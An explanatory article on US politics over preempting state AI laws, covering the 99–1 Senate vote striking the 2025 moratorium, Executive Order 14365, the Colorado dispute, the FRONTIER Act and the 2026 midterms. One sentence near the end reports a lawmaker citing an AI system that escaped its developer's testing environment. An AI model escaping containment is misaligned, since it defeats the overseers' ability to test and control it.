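Three Republican senators, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul, opposed the moratorium, and Collins became the fourth when she signed on to the amendment to strike it on Monday evening. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also became a cosponsor, according to the Congressional Record, and Ron Johnson had criticized the moratorium for weeks. That suggests between 51 and 53 votes to strike, if the Democrats held together. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, as saying that everyone realized overnight that "the votes weren't there" for the moratorium.

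Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, Cruz withdrew the compromise. He told the Senate that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests" and named China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) points out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

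His claim about the votes is also doubtful. Even with Blackburn's support, he could have lost if Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski had voted with the Democrats, though some of the four might have accepted the milder text.

Cruz then told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He proposed a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Every Republican therefore had to take a public position, even though the outcome was already settled. An election opponent could later use a vote for the moratorium to attack a senator on children's safety, and in many states that vote would have contradicted the senator's own governor. Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium.

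Republican leaders also needed nearly all their members for the final vote on the bill later that day, which they won 51–50 with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. Removing the moratorium ended Marjorie Taylor Greene's threat to vote against the bill in the House. Chilson said afterward that the leaders had wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party after the deal collapsed, and that nobody meant the tally as a real count. He supported the moratorium and so had reason to play down the defeat, but Cruz's request for a voice vote fits his account.

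Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision. He had announced on Sunday that he would not run again, and said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He also opposed the wider budget bill, so he had no reason to join a show of unity. These circumstances explain his freedom to vote alone better than his reasons for doing so. Chilson said Tillis had hardly been involved in the dispute.

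Most of the 52 Republicans who voted for removal moved to that side only after the moratorium had lost, so Nguyen reads too much into their votes in calling them "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital". The tally is good evidence that almost no Republican wanted to defend the moratorium publicly without Trump's backing, but weak evidence of how many wanted states to keep regulating AI. Some of the 52 may have disliked the provision all along and kept quiet, but the commitments senators made beforehand suggest a narrow majority for removal.

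### Did fear of advanced AI matter?

Some opponents of the moratorium worry that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Several of their organizations worked to defeat it. Transformer credited Americans for Responsible Innovation, the youth-led group Encode and the Institute for Law and AI, and wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. The Alliance for Secure AI, which launched that June, ran advertisements aimed at both the left and the right. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had criticized the moratorium in *The New York Times*, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

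But catastrophic risk hardly came up in the arguments that decided the vote. Blackburn's speech before the roll call was about children, online privacy, and the voices and likenesses of entertainers. The safety groups adapted their arguments to match. When Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the compromise, it wrote about the ELVIS Act and children's safety, not dangerous models. This was sensible lobbying, since those were the laws Blackburn cared about, but it means the groups' success is weak evidence of support for their main concern.

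Fear of advanced AI was more visible among the activists. Salon (2025) reported that in June Bannon called the leaders of AI companies the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" on his show. Joe Allen, who works on *War Room*, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought the central issue on the right was the religious belief that nothing should supersede human beings.

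These beliefs, and not only hostility to large companies, may have made Bannon and his audience more willing to fight. After the vote, though, he complained mostly about who controls the technology. He told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "completely unregulated AI driven by four people".

Transformer concluded that the vote was a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. It guessed that a moratorium limited to state rules on extreme risks, such as the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports this guess, because she was ready to accept a five-year pause on most AI laws as long as children and performers seemed protected. Paul and Hawley had broader objections, so it is less clear that they would have supported a narrower moratorium.

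## What happened when Republicans tried again to override state AI laws?

After the 99–1 vote, Republican leaders needed another bill that Congress was unlikely to reject. In November 2025 they chose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said on 17 November that they were seeking support for language to revive a ban on enforcing state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

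Trump backed this attempt the next evening, though he had kept quiet in public on the night the moratorium failed. On Truth Social, he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass it separately. He also accused some states of trying to build "DEI ideology" into AI models, a complaint that had played little part in the summer's debate.

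The NDAA was not subject to the Byrd rule, so supporters no longer had to present the provision as a budget measure. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the idea a poison pill on the day Scalise announced it. Scalise had not released any text, so Republicans could not tell which state laws they were being asked to give up.

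Several Republicans objected immediately. Florida governor Ron DeSantis wrote on X that stripping states of authority to regulate AI would be a subsidy to large technology companies and would stop states from acting on censorship, child safety and data centers' use of water and power. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had led the governors' letter in June, told Congress to drop the plan. Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote that federalism must be preserved. Josh Hawley called the provision terrible and wanted it kept out of the bill.

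On 25 November, 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject any moratorium, according to their national association, NAAG. They listed the kinds of state law at risk, including limits on software that landlords use to set rents, and asked Congress to write federal rules together with the states. Eleven were Republican state attorneys general, down from 15 in May. They included the attorney general of Louisiana, the home state of Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson.

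On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that leaders would look elsewhere. The final text, published five days later, left it out. Trump's endorsement had not been enough to get the measure into the bill, but that is weak evidence of whether an endorsement would have saved the moratorium in July, when Republicans could have kept it without Democratic votes.

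### The executive order of 11 December

The White House had already drafted a substitute. By 19 November reporters had seen a draft executive order that would set up a group to sue states and restrict their federal funding. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December. According to the official text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), federal policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order gives several parts of the government work to do:

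- **The Justice Department** had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy.
- **The Commerce Department** had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
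- **The Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90 days start only when Commerce publishes its list.

The order also revived Ted Cruz's broadband condition. Commerce must declare states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the part of the broadband fund left after the networks are paid for. The administration had cut the cost of those networks, so roughly $20 billion remained, far more than the $500 million that Cruz said his condition covered. Other agencies must consider attaching a similar condition to their discretionary grants. Under that condition, a state with an offending law could keep its grant only by signing an agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

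Finally, Trump told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The bill was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions addressed some of Republicans' objections from the previous month, but they limit only the proposed bill. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one.

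### Why an order cannot preempt state law

Preemption normally requires a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. An executive order only directs federal officials. It cannot make a state law unenforceable, and Trump effectively admitted this by requesting a preemption bill.

Three days before the signing, DeSantis wrote that an order could not preempt state legislation. Congress could, he wrote, but it had offered no coherent rules, only a ten-year "AI amnesty". Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group with little else in common with DeSantis, made the same argument in an op-ed quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Utah's Spencer Cox took a milder position, saying that he wanted a different order, centered on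 human flourishing, and that states must help protect children and families.

David Sacks replied that the issue was jurisdiction. He considered it plainly interstate commerce when a company develops a model in one state, trains it in another and sells it everywhere over the internet. He also promised that the administration would leave child safety laws alone and target only the most excessive state AI laws.

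Sacks was right that Congress could regulate such a market, but that power alone does not bar states from regulating it when Congress has not acted. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it far more than they help the state. But in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike therefore starts with a strong defense against this kind of challenge.

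The FTC's part of the plan rests on a more inventive argument, that state laws on algorithmic discrimination can push developers into deception, which federal law forbids. For example, a developer might find that its hiring software ranks older applicants lower, and adjust the scores to comply with such a state law. In the administration's view, the adjusted scores are less truthful, so the state has pushed the developer into deceiving employers. But the developer could obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. State consumer laws have also gone further than the FTC's statute for decades, and the statute has not displaced them.

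Withholding money is the more practical threat, since a state may back down before any court rules. But Congress controls the conditions on federal grants, and it never made BEAD funding depend on a state's AI laws. The order allows for this by making states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A state that lost money would have good grounds to sue.

### What the order achieved in its first year

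Colorado was the main target. Its law is the only state law the order names, and the order says that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged the law, Colorado's AI Act, in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the state had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

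This is the closest the administration has come to a victory over a state law, but it was only partly responsible. Polis had long had misgivings about the act, and Colorado legislators had already postponed it in 2025, months before the order. The lawsuits added a reason to agree quickly on a weaker law, but they set no precedent that the government could use against other states.

On 1 July 2026, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's original act where the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts in any case, so the FTC's theory will matter only if a judge adopts it.

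The Commerce list was due on 11 March 2026, and the broadband penalty and the FCC's proceeding both depend on it. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's preemption efforts, published on 29 November, mentions neither a published list nor a state that has lost money. A penalty on the scale of the BEAD threat would probably have been reported, though grant officials may still have faced quieter pressure.

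Informal pressure on Republican state lawmakers seems to have worked better. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Republican legislative leaders that it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia and considered it unfixable. The bill, which would have made developers of the most advanced models publish plans for public safety and child protection, did not pass. Sacks's promise about child safety was too narrow to protect a bill that combined child safety with duties on model developers. In Florida, the state Senate approved a set of AI protections that DeSantis had asked for, but the House did not take them up in the regular session. Its speaker agreed with Trump that AI was a federal matter.

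Democratic states had less reason to heed the president's order. New York's governor signed a safety law for advanced models later in December 2025, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The order may therefore have restrained the states whose laws worried the industry least.

### Obernolte changes his offer

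The White House published its proposals for a bill on 20 March 2026, again asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The politics shifted the next month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, whose analysis had helped defeat the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, described a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI.

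In June, Jay Obernolte published a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have given Republicans preemption and Democrats federal safety rules in a single measure. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that only a bill written by both parties would survive changes of Congress and president. After seven weeks of comments they introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. The terms had moved a long way from the moratorium that Obernolte defended in 2025:

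| Measure | State rules blocked | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop models | Three years | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No limit in the preemption section | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |

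The June draft drew criticism from both sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to loss of control over AI but opposed the preemption. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort but disliked the audits. Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock judged the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced models so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

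The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is much stricter with companies than anything Republican leaders had previously supported. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, and the largest developers would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident such as a cyberattack without human oversight. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

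The bill's preemption would not affect most of the laws at issue in the 2025 fight. Tennessee could still enforce the ELVIS Act, and Utah could still require businesses to disclose their use of chatbots, because neither law concerns catastrophic risk. The bill also expressly preserves generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for those who use AI systems. State attorneys general who opt in could sue to enforce the federal duties.

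The laws most exposed are those on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. The bill leaves unclear whether these states could keep enforcing them, a question Congress should not leave to a court. Under the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. California could keep enforcing its 2025 safety law if "new" means new since the federal act, but not if it means any duty that the state itself created. The word "enforce" favors the second reading, as does a document from Trahan's office that described the three states' laws in the June draft as "federalized".

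Two other Republicans joined Obernolte in sponsoring the bill. Scott Franklin of Florida liked that it spared startups. Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and said that guardrails and innovation were not opposites, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It still had very few Republican sponsors and no obvious route to a vote.

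### The leadership hesitates

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes senior Republicans' positions on 15 September. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." In June 2025 he had asked Greene to accept the moratorium on the understanding that federal legislation would probably follow. His new remark gave her suspicion some support, though he was answering calls to slow AI development and so did not rule out every federal rule.

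In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill whose details they had not released. Cruz was helping, and wanted his committee to vote on AI legislation if both parties agreed. In 2025, he had tried to pass the moratorium with Republican votes alone. Hawley wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, under a bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to design the rules first, with Congress perhaps writing some of them into law.

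Marsha Blackburn had made her own proposal in December 2025, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would replace differing state laws with federal protections for children, creators and conservatives. This was consistent with her position when she broke with Cruz.

Republican leaders do not appear to have tried again to put preemption in the defense bill in 2026. The AI proposal that surfaced there was an antitrust exemption, which senators had sought to add (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

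### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Republicans will also lose the committee chairs and control of the agenda, which let them put the moratorium in a budget bill and then consider trying again through the NDAA. A ban on state AI laws that offers no federal rules in their place now has almost no chance of passing Congress.

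Trahan has already increased her demands for a deal. On 19 November she published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but the federal law would override weaker ones. This would remove Carson's objection about a ceiling. It would also deny companies much of what they want from preemption, because California could keep setting a stricter rule that they would have to follow nationwide.

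A floor can also be hard to apply. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, so the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would clearly be more protective. But a state might allow ten days and require the company to tell the public as well as the government. Someone would then have to decide whether the wider disclosure makes up for the delay, and if Congress does not say who, the companies and the states will litigate the question.

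Any such bill would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. It would also need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, while Trump has asked for a standard that burdens companies as little as possible. The executive order remains in effect, and the task force can keep suing states without the new Congress's approval.
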